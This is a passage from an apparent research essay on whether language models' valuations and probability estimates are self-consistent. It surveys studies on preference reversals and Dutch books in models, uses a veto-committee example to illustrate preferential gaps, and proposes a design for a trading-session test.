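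Stated prices can also conflict with choices. Someone who says a 50 percent chance of $30 is worth $12 to her contradicts that price if she then chooses the gamble over a certain $14. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the study of such conflicts in people to experiments on "preference reversals" by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for a similar conflict in six models. They described what a traveler or renter wanted and asked the models for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. They also presented two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

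Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $220, and up to $500 for one listed at $360. The first flight is then worth $180 more than its price and the second $140 more, so the second would have to be $40 cheaper to match the first. If the model instead estimates that the second could cost $30 more and still match the first, that answer favors the second flight even though the maximum prices favor the first.

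The researchers asked 300 questions 15 times each, in separate conversations. For each set of items, they found the dollar values that best fitted all the average answers. The middle columns show the typical remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices. The last two columns cover 48 comparisons in which the stated prices and the swap question should have agreed.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Clear disagreement | Clearly opposite choice |
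|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

Which model does best depends on the measure. Qwen has the fewest clear disagreements but the largest errors on flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one conversation to the next, which makes a disagreement harder to establish. Gemini has the smallest errors on flights and hotels, and GPT-5.5 has fairly small errors and only one opposite choice.

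Ford and colleagues also split a change, such as a longer flight, into small steps. The sum of GPT-OSS 120B's answers for the steps differed from its answer for the whole change by 8 percent of the price with two steps and 36 percent with 16. If a model traded on such answers, and its answers for the reverse trades matched, a trader could profit by moving it in one direction in small steps and back in a single trade.

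These results are strong evidence against a single set of dollar values, but a veto committee would fail the same test. Suppose two hotel rooms have the same listed price, and two committee members value them as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| First member | $200 | $260 |
| Second member | $240 | $210 |
| Committee's buying price | $200 | $210 |

The buying prices suggest that B is better by $10. But if the committee already has A, the second member will veto a swap unless B is at least $30 cheaper. The committee's answers conflict, even though nobody can money-pump it. No single price change would make the committee indifferent, so asking for one assumes that it has no gap.

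Asking about the swap in both directions would distinguish the committee from an exploitable agent. The first member needs a $60 discount to go from B back to A, so the committee wants a discount in both directions. An agent with a single ranking would pay exactly as much to swap one way as it demands to swap back, and an exploitable agent would pay more than it demands. Ford and colleagues asked about each pair in only one direction and didn't ask for selling prices.

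### Betting against a model's answers

Some researchers measure exploitability directly by calculating what a trader could earn. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did this for beliefs in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and treated each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 40.00 percent that a stock's next return would be in one range, 38.33 percent that it would be in the neighboring range, and 81.67 percent that it would be in either. A trader could buy the two separate bets for 78.33 cents and sell the combined bet for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents.

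The average guaranteed profit from exploiting a model ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS 120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Noise explains little of the profit from GPT-OSS 120B, which gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions. But the profit almost vanished when the researchers put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt instead of asking them in separate conversations.

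*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) that turned language models' intransitive choices into money pumps. These pumps show that the intransitive choices can be exploited, but they don't test what a model does when its preferences leave two options unranked.

### From single prompts to a trading session

A model that answers a question about selling a mug doesn't own one, gains nothing from the sale, and usually starts the next conversation with no memory of the last. Its reply describes what an owner would do. Selling at $5.17 in one conversation and buying at $7.89 in another is a money pump only if both trades happen on the same account. That can happen when, for example, a company uses one model to handle thousands of separate purchases and sales.

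An agent that keeps a record of its trades could refuse to pay $8 for a mug it has just sold for $5. If it follows Thornley's policy, it could trade across a preferential gap once and then refuse anything worse than what it gave up. But when Song and colleagues showed models their own recent choices, the models became less transitive.

Two existing games have some of what a better test would need. In the trading game in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), agents have inventories and negotiate exchanges, but the rules assign a value to every item and allow only one trade. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a market in which agents produce, barter and consume three goods over many rounds. Its rules also set which goods each agent needs, so neither game could reveal gaps in a model's own preferences.

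A full test would combine a continuing market with items that the model has to value for itself. It would need the following:

- **Real holdings.** Trades should change an account that the model can use later in the session, for example to buy tool calls for a task.
- **Both starting points.** Some sessions should begin with A and others with B, with the labels and wording varied.
- **Sweeteners of several sizes.** A committee should refuse small improvements across the gap and accept any improvement to what it already has.
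- **Buying and selling at named prices.** Yes-or-no offers would avoid the words "minimum" and "maximum".
- **Chains of offers.** After a swap from A to B, the trader should offer A−, to see whether the model ends up with less than it started with.
- **Sessions with and without records.** The same offers should come once with the full trading history in view and once in separate conversations.

The last comparison would show whether a safe result comes from the model's preferences or from its memory. A model that keeps what it has in every separate conversation is safe without records, as a veto committee is. If it accepts each losing trade in a separate conversation but stops when it can see its account, anyone who deploys it has to make sure it can always see that account.
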